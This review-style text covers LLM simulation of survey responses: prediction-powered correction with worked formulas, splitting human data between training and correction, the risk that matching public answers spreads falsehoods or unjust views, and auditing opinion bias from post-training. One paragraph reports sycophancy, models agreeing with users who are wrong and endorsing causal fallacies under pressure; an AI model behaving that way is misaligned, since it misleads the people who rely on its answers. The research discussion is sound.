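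The regression needs few examples, which is a reason for caution because it may be learning little more than a typical share. On the World Values Survey, when the prompt named no group, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction, though their scores had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before. The regression had most likely learned to ignore the models' estimates and predict the same distribution every time. The results for separate groups fit this explanation. In a survey about science and health, correction raised the average score from 81 to 89 for western Africa but lowered it from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand, where the models had been more accurate.

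The regression also has too little information to correct some errors. In the example above, it must give both 20% options the same corrected share, although people chose one five times as often as the other. *LLM Human Response Alignment* describes a correction that uses all of a model's repeated answers, whereas earlier methods reduced them to a single number. On several tasks, this correction cut the uncorrected model's prediction error by more than half.

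### How rectification works

In rectification, researchers ask a small random sample of people the new question and use their answers to correct the model's estimate. They don't have to assume, as they would with a learned map, that the model's errors on old questions resemble its errors on the new one. The usual version is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a population supports a policy. The model predicts an answer for each of $N$ people from their profiles, which costs almost nothing, and a further $n$ people answer the question themselves. Write $Y$ for a person's real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $f(X)$ for the model's prediction from that person's profile $X$. The rectified estimate is

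$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big),$$

where the $\tilde X_j$ are the profiles in the large pool. This is the model's average over the pool plus the average difference between human answers and the model's predictions in the sample.

Suppose a model predicts 70% support among 10,000 people. For the 200 real respondents it predicts 66%, but only 52% of them say yes. The model is therefore 14 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70% − 14 points = 56%. A pollster who ignored the model would report 52%. The corrected estimate is 4 points higher because, judging by their profiles, the 200 respondents happen to be a little less supportive than the population (66% versus 70%).

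However poor the model is, the estimate is right on average over many random samples, because the model's bias cancels:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\theta]=\mathbb E[f(X)]+\mathbb E[Y]-\mathbb E[f(X)]=\mathbb E[Y].$$

This holds only if the respondents are a random sample from the same population as the pool and the model has not been trained on their answers.

A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. Researchers therefore give the model a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

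$$\hat\theta(\lambda)=\bar Y+\lambda\big(\bar f_{\text{pool}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

In the example this is 52% plus $\lambda$ times 4 points. A weight of 1 gives the original 56%, and a weight of 0 gives the human average. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\theta(\lambda)\big)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda f)}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

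With a large pool, the last term is close to zero. The numerator of the other term expands to $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$, which is smallest when

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad\text{leaving}\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\theta(\lambda^*)\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions of those answers. If $\lambda^*$ is not between 0 and 1, researchers use whichever of the two is nearer. Giving the model full weight is worse than ignoring it whenever the covariance is less than half of $\mathrm{Var}(f)$.

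The table shows this calculation for the example, assuming the model predicts a plain yes or no for each person. The 200 respondents alone give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.5 points.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Best weight | Corrected estimate | Standard error at best weight | Standard error at full weight | Equivalent number of respondents at best weight |
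|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 52.9% | 3.5 points | 4.3 points | 208 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 53.7% | 3.2 points | 3.7 points | 237 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 54.6% | 2.8 points | 3.1 points | 309 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that a model's usefulness for correction therefore differs from its accuracy. A model that predicts the same figure for everybody adds nothing, even if the figure is exactly right on average. If a model's predictions are always too high by the same amount, a handful of respondents can correct them completely. The model that simulated older Europeans in the study by Garzón and colleagues would have been nearly useless for correction on the savings question, because it gave almost everyone the same answer.

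### What correction gains on real surveys

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on two large datasets. One contains behavioural economics questions with simulated answers from GPT-4o, and the other is a 2024 political survey with simulated answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They treated all the real respondents as the population and drew repeated samples from it. Compared with the plain human average, rectification with the best weight reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first and 40 of the 133 in the second.

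Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by changing how many people answered each question. If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the best allocation gives each question respondents in proportion to $\sqrt{A}$, where $A=\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda^*f)$ is the variance the model leaves unexplained. $A$ is unknown before the survey, so they predicted it from each question's wording, using earlier questions with both human and model answers. Together, reallocation and rectification reduced the error by 11.4% and 10.5%, which would let a pollster get the same accuracy with about a tenth fewer responses.

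Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared correction directly with training. They estimated Americans' average daily calorie intake from a national health survey, and the average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated answers using four methods. Two used prompts containing either a person's demographic details or a character sketch that also drew on their earlier answers. The other two used fine-tuning, either on earlier rounds of the same survey or on SubPOP. For each estimate, they held back 100 human responses for correction.

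Without correction, the four language-model methods gave estimates that were off by 35% to 86% on average. A simple baseline with no language model, which used the previous day's food diary or random answers, was off by 24%. Training on SubPOP did worst, largely because its estimates of calorie intake were off by 181%. Calorie intake is very unlike the multiple-choice opinions in the SubPOP training data.

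Rectification with a tuned weight reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 4.3% for three of the methods and to 5.4% for the character sketches. Most of this accuracy came from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the model was about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human average. Including the model improved the estimates as much as adding 1% to 7% more respondents would have on average, and 14% at best. Giving the model full weight worsened them as much as losing 32% to 43% of the respondents would have.

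The gains are small because a profile predicts little about an individual. Krsteski and colleagues plot women aged 66 to 70 with the same race, similar weight and no special diet, whose reported intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories a day. The model has no information to tell them apart. The result still supports correcting a simulation over leaving it uncorrected, since the uncorrected methods also failed to produce valid confidence intervals, but it gives a pollster much less reason to prefer a corrected simulation to the human sample alone.

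### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Researchers can combine training and correction, as long as they use different people's answers for each. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 responses from the health survey between the two in various proportions. The error was lowest when they used 20% for training and 80% for correction. Larger training shares made the estimates more precise on average, but also more biased and less predictable. They recommend using 60% to 80% of the responses for correction.

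Ye and colleagues derive a rule for the split. Training on $s$ of the $n$ human answers reduces the variance of the model's errors along a curve $as^{-\alpha}+b$, but leaves only $n-s$ answers for correction. The best split therefore minimises

$$\frac{as^{-\alpha}+b}{n-s}.$$

Here $b$ is the variance that no amount of training removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly training reduces the rest. Training improves on the plain human average only if the trained model explains a share of the variation in human answers that is larger than the share of the answers used to train it.

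They tested the rule by estimating the average score that critics gave to about 80,000 wines, using a model that read the text of each review. With 10,000 human scores, the rule assigned about 10% of them to training, close to the best split found by trial. Combining training with correction required roughly half as many human scores as a plain average, which uses no model, for the same precision. Training on all the scores without correction gave a typical error 2.2 to 3.2 times that of the plain average, mostly because the model's predictions were consistently too low.

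The saving is far larger than in the opinion surveys, probably because the inputs are more informative. A wine review reveals much more about the critic's score than age, income and party reveal about a respondent's answer.

Ye and colleagues also argue that a model whose estimates will be corrected with human answers needs a different training objective. Ordinary training penalises every error, but the correction removes any constant error, so they penalise only the variance of the errors. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42% compared with the usual squared-error objective. When they first subtracted the average from the training scores, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 2.4%, so on this dataset that simple step achieved nearly the same reduction.

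### When researchers need more than an average

Rectification produces one number for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate, not a set of simulated people whose answers the researcher can analyse in new ways. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods with this wider aim in mind. It used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The methods could learn from a pilot sample of 74 people and had to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

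Choi and colleagues scored each person by how much more accurate that person rated the true claims than the false ones. They then checked whether the simulated scores matched the real ones in their distribution, in their relationships with 12 characteristics such as age and political orientation, and in which individuals scored high.

| Method | Match of relationships (1 is perfect) | Wasserstein distance between score distributions | Correlation across individuals |
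|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, one claim at a time, no examples | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompting, all claims together, with examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning performed best, but only when the researchers added a small classifier to choose among the answer options. When the fine-tuned model wrote its answers as text, it was among the weakest methods. The classifier version's lead is also uncertain, because its confidence interval overlaps that of the best prompting method on every measure in the table, and all the results come from a single pilot sample and one training run.

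Choi and colleagues could test rectification only on average ratings. The real average for false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The prompted models' estimates ranged from 1.77 to 2.06 before correction and from 2.11 to 2.12 afterwards. Correction helped the worst model and made the other three slightly less accurate. Because the four corrected estimates are nearly identical, they probably reflect little besides the answers of the 74 people in the pilot. A sample that small has substantial sampling error, which correction adds to estimates that were already accurate.

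The experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't use the same answers for both training and correction. The ordinary fine-tuned model estimated 1.57 for the false claims, well below the true value of 2.04, and correction raised the estimate only to 1.58. A model that has memorised the pilot answers appears to make no errors on them, so the correction is close to zero however wrong the model is about other people.

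### What correction leaves in place

Rectification, like Distribution Shift Alignment, keeps any response bias in the survey. In the calorie study, people reported their intake from memory, so if they forgot snacks, even a perfectly corrected estimate would leave out the snacks. Rectification also doesn't correct for any differences between people who declined to take part and those who answered.

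Correction changes only the estimate. Krsteski and colleagues note that the simulated answers remain biased, which matters to a researcher who wants to ask the simulated people a follow-up question. For that purpose, they recommend fine-tuning the model on the available human responses. For an assistant, correction has the advantage of leaving the model's answers to users unchanged.

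## The case against making human-like answers the goal

Training on human answers, unlike correction, changes the answers a model gives its users. People who oppose human-likeness as a goal argue that many people are mistaken about facts and many hold views that deny others equal rights. A model that matched human answers perfectly would reproduce those mistakes and views. These objections apply mainly to assistants, because a simulator is supposed to reproduce people's mistakes.

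### Why perfect imitation reproduces error

Minimising the forward KL divergence, as the standard training method does, amounts to minimising the cross-entropy

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who choose answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. For any positive $x$, $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. It follows that

$$H(p,p)-H(p,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}\;\le\;\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}-1\right)\le 0,$$

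so the cross-entropy is lowest when $q=p$ and higher everywhere else. The correct answer does not appear in the calculation. If a perfectly trained model samples its answers, it is therefore right exactly as often as people are. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is right when the most popular answer is right and wrong when that answer is wrong.

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. People's answers split 25/60/15, and the model's probabilities before training are 90/8/2. Training the model to match people exactly lowers its cross-entropy against their answers from 2.13 to 0.94, the minimum, but it also lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 25%. On this question, the model would then do worse than random guessing if it sampled its answer, and would always be wrong if it gave its most probable one.

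The first training step pushes the model away from the correct answer, A. Language models turn a score for each option into a probability, and the step lowers each score in proportion to $q_k-p_k$, the model's probability for option $k$ minus the share of people who chose it. That difference is 0.65 for A and negative for the two wrong answers, so A's score falls and theirs rise. The penalty is equally severe whether the model differs from people because it is more accurate or because it predicted their answers badly.

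Real training stops short of the optimum, so a moderately trained model might lose confidence in true answers before it starts to prefer false ones. If the probabilities in the example moved in a straight line towards the human ones, A would remain the top answer for about 70% of the way. Halfway, the model would put 58% on A and 34% on B. The argument is also weaker where most people are right. If 60% of people choose the truth, a matched model that gives its top answer is right every time. Imitation does most damage where a majority shares a misconception, though even then there are sometimes ways to extract the truth from people's answers.

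Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests public knowledge of global statistics, has found many such questions. According to its *Fact Question 1*, pollsters asked 12,000 people in 14 countries what share of girls in low-income countries finish primary school. Only 7% chose the correct answer, 60%, from three options. A model that matched these responses perfectly would also be right 7% of the time if it sampled its answers, and never if it always gave its most likely answer.

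That question was one of twelve. People got 2.2 right on average, when random guessing would get 4. As many as 15% got all twelve wrong, which would happen to fewer than 1% of random guessers, so Gapminder concludes that the respondents had false beliefs and did not merely lack knowledge. WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's teaching guide, reports that several chatbots easily outscored people in a test at the start of 2025, although the chatbots still had some misconceptions. Training chatbots to match the public's answers would therefore make them less accurate on such questions.

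The invented split of 25/60/15 is also realistic. Firstlinks' *Gapminder Test 2018 on Global Development* reports the answers of 4,571 newsletter readers who were asked why the United Nations expects the world's population to grow by another 4 billion by 2100. Of these readers, 23% chose the correct answer, more adults, while 55% chose more very old people and 21% chose more children. The readers chose to take the quiz, so their answers don't represent the public's.

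Gapminder's twelve questions are not typical of factual questions. The foundation wrote them itself and dropped a thirteenth because 87% of people got it right. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports better results. People in the European Union judged ten scientific statements true or false, and the share who were right ranged from 42% to 84% across the statements, with an average of 61%. But only 54% rejected the claim that government laboratories have produced viruses to control our freedom. An assistant that sampled from this distribution would fail to reject that conspiracy theory almost half the time.

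### Imitative falsehoods

Models can pick up misconceptions from ordinary training text, without any survey data. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced the term imitative falsehood for a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned to imitate. Better imitation should make such answers more common. To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on topics including health, law, conspiracy theories and superstitions. They tested many of the questions on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right.

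The largest version of GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did best, avoiding falsehoods on 58% of the questions. But "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model scored 17% lower than a model a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless description of a mirror.

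To check whether odd wording was the problem, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, which turned it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models then did better than smaller ones, as they usually do, so the problem came mostly from the misconceptions.

The comparison with people is weaker because the human score of 94% came from a single researcher with internet access, and nobody surveyed the public on these questions. TruthfulQA shows that a model can learn falsehoods by imitating web text, but not how often a model matched to a survey would repeat them. People who write on the web are not a random sample, so a false belief may be much more or much less common in web text than in the population.

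Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. The benchmark's January 2025 update, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. Scores seemed to rise with size even among base models, possibly because a capable base model recognises a quiz and predicts the answer a well-informed writer would give. That would fit the proof above, which applies to how people answer in a particular context. But base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training appears to add truthfulness that imitation alone does not.

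Post-training can import human error in another way. Models trained on human approval tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy even in theorem proving, and reports that models will endorse fallacies about cause and effect under pressure. Sycophancy is different from matching a population's answers, but both come from treating people's responses as the standard of success.

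Recent scores need caution because parts of the benchmark are easy to game. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version is meant to prevent this by offering one true and one false answer. But in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations, were enough to tell true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation matters most, which makes sense because the truth about a misconception is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which the same features barely help. These problems do not affect the original finding about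 GPT-3, which rests on full answers that the model wrote and people checked.

### Simulated people who know too much

The model in the worked example puts 90% on the truth, which would make it a useful assistant but a poor simulator, since its total variation distance from people's answers is 0.65. The same problem arose in practice with older Europeans' answers to arithmetic questions about savings, and researchers had noticed it several years earlier.

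In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI's models play the participants in four classic experiments. They varied only the participant's title and surname, as in "Ms. Olson". In some experiments, the results resembled those of human participants. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks to the end of the series, as did 75 of 100 simulated participants.

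Aher and colleagues also tested simulated participants on general knowledge, using five questions that other researchers had put to 52 people, such as how many bones an adult has, and five of their own. With ChatGPT, GPT-4 and one slightly older model, at least half the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to each of the first five questions. Most also gave the correct melting point of aluminium, 660°C. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. Smaller and older models showed it less, and the researchers suspect that post-training meant to make models more truthful causes it.

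The paper gives two examples of the harm. A tutoring program built on the assumption that every student knows aluminium's melting point will teach badly. And when GPT-4 was asked for a story about a five-year-old thinking of a trip to the moon, it made the story unbelievable by having the child correctly divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Larger models don't necessarily fix this. Garzón and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger models may match people's general patterns better but exaggerate distortions of this kind. They propose training on survey data as a possible remedy, but that would work by teaching the model to give wrong answers, as in the worked example, where training lowered the correct answer from 90% to 25%.

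A good simulator also has to assign errors to the people who would make them. Choi (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used profiles from three online surveys to simulate who believes and shares misinformation. The simulated answers matched the broad distribution of the real ones but correlated only modestly with them. They greatly overstated how well a person's attitudes and behaviour predict belief in misinformation, and largely left out the influence of personal networks. Choi concludes that such simulations are more useful for studying how models depart from human judgement than for replacing respondents.

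Prompting, like training, can make a simulator give wrong answers where people would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulations of 1,052 people in the United States were more accurate and less distorted when they drew on each person's own interview or survey answers. Putting these answers in the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the same model can still answer correctly when someone asks it a factual question directly.

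### When many people hold an unjust view

In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders say it is never justified for a man to beat his wife (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*). Only 23% of people in Tajikistan say the same, and most there choose an answer somewhere between "never" and "always". An assistant matched to Tajikistan's answers would fail to condemn wife-beating about three times in four, and even one matched to New Zealand's would fail about one time in eleven.

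The argument from justice is that popularity cannot make either failure acceptable. A majority may reasonably decide how much the government spends on schools, but its approval does not give a husband the right to hit his wife. The argument applies to any population in which some people hold such views, and it doesn't assume that Western publics are right about everything. It requires only that some answers are indefensible however many people give them, not that every moral question has one correct answer.

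Zhou and colleagues asked whether models that are less Western in outlook also endorse more of these answers. They put World Values Survey questions to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers resembled those of the country's people, and compared this ranking with others based on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) the countries are. A correlation of 1 would mean two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

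In the second half of the study, three language models judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models classified it as one.

| Model | Correlation with Western countries | Correlation with democracy | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, Southeast Asian charter | Violations, Arab charter | Violations, African charter |
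|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were "2% to 4% more likely" to produce output that violates human rights. They conclude that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs grows as models become more culturally representative.

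The table supports this only weakly. The 2% to 4% is a difference in percentage points, found under the Universal Declaration and only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five by this measure, had almost the same rate as Qwen. Llama-3 had a higher rate than Qwen under all four charters, and BLOOM had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 under all three regional ones. Without GPT-4, little of the pattern remains, and GPT-4 differs from BLOOM in size, age and safety training as well as in outlook. Both GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed with the statement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

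The measurement is also unreliable. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM served as the judges, so each helped judge its own answers. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed, for example, over whether being reluctant to live next door to drug addicts violates anyone's rights. A human rights expert settled the disputed cases, and the model judges matched the final verdicts 91% of the time. But if about 14% of those answers were violations, as in the study overall, a judge that never found a violation would have been right 86% of the time. The 9% error rate is also larger than the differences between models, which are 2 to 4 points.

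Some of the supposed violations were descriptions rather than endorsements. When asked how often the authorities prevent opposition candidates from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, though in many countries it would be an accurate report.

Finally, all five models are now several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues did not train any of them on the survey, so their comparison can't show what distributional matching would do to a model. The survey answers themselves are much better evidence for the argument from justice, because a matched model would have to reproduce them.

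### Leaving out questions that have a true answer

Supporters of training can reply that developers don't need to train an assistant on the public's factual mistakes. They could train it to match human answers about education spending and leave out the questions about girls' schooling. That would remove the direct conflict with truth, but someone would have to decide which questions to leave out.

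Surveys can mix factual questions with other kinds. The World Values Survey includes the factual question about opposition candidates, but it also asks whether immigration strengthens cultural diversity, which is partly factual and partly depends on what "strengthens" means. It asks about belief in God too. The question of whether God exists may well have a true answer, but no public evidence settles it, and the same goes for predictions about robots in 30 years' time. Whether a question has a true answer is therefore the wrong test. Lin and colleagues use a more practical standard, close to that of a scientific article or Wikipedia, under which true claims usually have reliable public evidence behind them. "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false by this standard.

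Careful people still disagree about which answers are true. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of their questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. They marked 6% of a second researcher's answers as false. They suspect that haste explains some of this, so the real disagreement may be smaller. It would probably be larger on questions that are hard to classify, since Lin and colleagues chose questions whose answers they could document.

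Neither experts nor the public is an obvious choice to decide the disputed cases. In the Eurobarometer survey, 70% of people thought decisions about science and technology should depend mainly on the advice of experts, and 28% on what the majority thinks. Yet half also agreed that people can no longer trust scientists to tell the truth about controversial issues, because scientists depend more and more on money from industry. Letting the public sort the questions would hardly be safer, since only 58% knew that human activity, not natural cycles, causes most climate change, and some of the others might well call it a matter of opinion.

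The two kinds of sorting mistake are not equally harmful. If a developer mistakes a question of opinion for one of fact and leaves it out, the model keeps the answer it had, along with any slant from earlier training. If the developer mistakes a question of fact for one of opinion, training pushes the model towards the public's mistake. For an assistant, this is a good reason to leave out doubtful questions. Training on the remaining questions may still change what the model says about facts, so researchers have to measure that effect. Filtering also doesn't address the argument from justice, because the questions that remain are the ones about values.

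### Reporting what people say

A better reply is to present human answers as a distribution of what people say. The assistant can truthfully report that 77% of Tajikistanis do not say wife-beating is never justified, and then condemn those attitudes.

Survey training already does something similar by naming a group in the prompt, but the label may make little difference. In Cao and colleagues' trained model, the country's name had little influence on the answers. Such a model might also fail to distinguish "how would people answer this?" from the plain question. That failure matters most for an assistant, but Cao and colleagues did not test for it.

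Wording can change a model's factual answers even without such training. In *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling put Gapminder questions to chatbots in 108 different phrasings. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for text for a museum poster, it gave North America's share of the world's waste as about 42%. When they asked it to explain its choice step by step, it gave the correct figure, about 14%. A label in the prompt is also wording, so the model may not always respond to it correctly.

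Keeping the simulator and the assistant separate is safer. Low-rank adaptation makes this easy, because a developer can switch the added parameters on to predict a survey and off to answer a user. The separation largely answers the argument from truth, provided the simulator's output is labeled as simulated when people see it. It also rules out an assistant whose own answers are distributed like the public's, which is the form of pluralism the critics object to.

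### A floor of rights

Developers who do want an assistant to reflect a population's values could train it to match people's answers except where these violate basic rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them, but they expect it to only partly resolve the conflict between matching people's answers and protecting rights.

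A little arithmetic shows why the conflict remains. Suppose the floor rules out a set of answers that a share $p_F$ of the population gives, and the model may put a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ on them. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\ \ge\ p_F-\varepsilon .$$

If the floor rules out every answer to the question about wife-beating except "never justified", and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the distance from public opinion is at least 0.09 for New Zealand and 0.77 for Tajikistan, whatever the training method. GPT-3.5 chose "never justified" without any floor, so a floor makes a model least representative of the populations that already differ most from it. Someone who puts equal rights first will accept this, but could not accurately describe the model as representing everybody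 equally well.

Someone also has to decide what the floor includes. The four charters largely agree on principles such as dignity and equality, which makes this easier, and a floor that covered only violence and equal legal status would not affect most survey questions. But the ranking of models depended on the charter. GPT-3.5 had the second-lowest violation rate under the Universal Declaration and the highest under the Southeast Asian charter. Some of this difference may be noise from the model judges. However, the dispute about unwanted neighbours was between people, and a developer would have to settle many like it.

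A floor should also apply only to what an assistant endorses. The assistant should still be able to report that a country bars opposition candidates, or that most of its people excuse domestic violence. A simulator should have no floor. A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Tajikistan needs to know that 77% of people there will not say it is "never" justified, and a simulator that hid this would be useless to it.

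## Whether a gap from human answers reveals bias added in training

A developer who rejects human-likeness as a goal can still use survey answers to audit a model. If post-training moves an assistant towards one group's opinions and away from another's, comparing its answers with survey answers may reveal the shift, and the developer can decide whether it is welcome. Finding a gap between a model and a population is fairly easy, but finding its cause is much harder.

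### How an audit works

The auditor puts the same survey questions to a base model and to each version that the developer saved during post-training. For each version $m$ and population group $g$, the auditor averages the distance between their answers over all the questions and calls the result $d(m,g)$. The effect of a training stage on that distance is

$$\Delta_g=d(m_{\text{after}},g)-d(m_{\text{before}},g),$$

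which is negative if the stage brought the model closer to the group.

In an invented example, a survey asks whether people support, are unsure about or oppose a policy. Among liberals, 60% support it, 20% are unsure and 20% oppose it. Among conservatives, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, in scale steps, for three versions of a model.

| Version | Support / unsure / oppose | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
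|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 / 25 / 35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After training on example answers | 65 / 20 / 15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After training on human preferences | 67 / 19 / 14 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Noise floor | | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The noise floor is the distance that chance produces between two random halves of a group's respondents. If one half of the liberals answers 62/18/20 and the other 58/22/20, the distance is 0.04. The auditor averages this distance over many random splits. Because each half is smaller than the whole group, the floor is about twice the whole group's sampling error, which makes it a cautious standard.

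The first stage moved the model 0.25 steps closer to liberals and 0.45 steps further from conservatives, both far above the floor. The second stage changed each distance by only 0.03, which is below the floor. The auditor would therefore attribute the shift to the example answers rather than the preference training. A real audit needs hundreds of questions, because the answer to a single question is weak evidence of a model's general outlook.

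### The first two large audits

Santurkar and colleagues compared survey answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.79 for alignment with the population as a whole, and its post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.70. The mismatch between models and American groups was about as large as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Post-trained models had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden. The models poorly reflected the opinions of widowed people and those aged 65 or over.

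The gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 combines the effect of post-training with that of a different starting point, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a line of models that began with another base model, code-davinci-002. What looks like a slant added by post-training may therefore come partly from the difference in base models.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one post-trained Anthropic model and found that its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions the model was much more certain than people in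 any country surveyed. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes through a stereotype. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, with no country named, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians choose. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, it assigned 74% to "morally unacceptable" and only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians choose. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages.

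The cause of the Western lean is uncertain. The model learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its answers were North American, so either could explain it. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This suggests that human feedback was not the main cause, unless their measure was too crude to detect its effect.

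### When the model chooses a letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that these audits reveal more about the groups than about the models. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The spread of Americans' answers varies greatly by question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, for example, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The spread of a base model's option probabilities was about the same for every question.

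This was because the models favoured the letter A. With the answers in the census's order, GPT-2 appeared to represent a mostly male population, and reversing them would make it appear mostly female. When the researchers replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I, probably because so many English sentences begin with that word. Post-trained models favoured A about as strongly as base models did.

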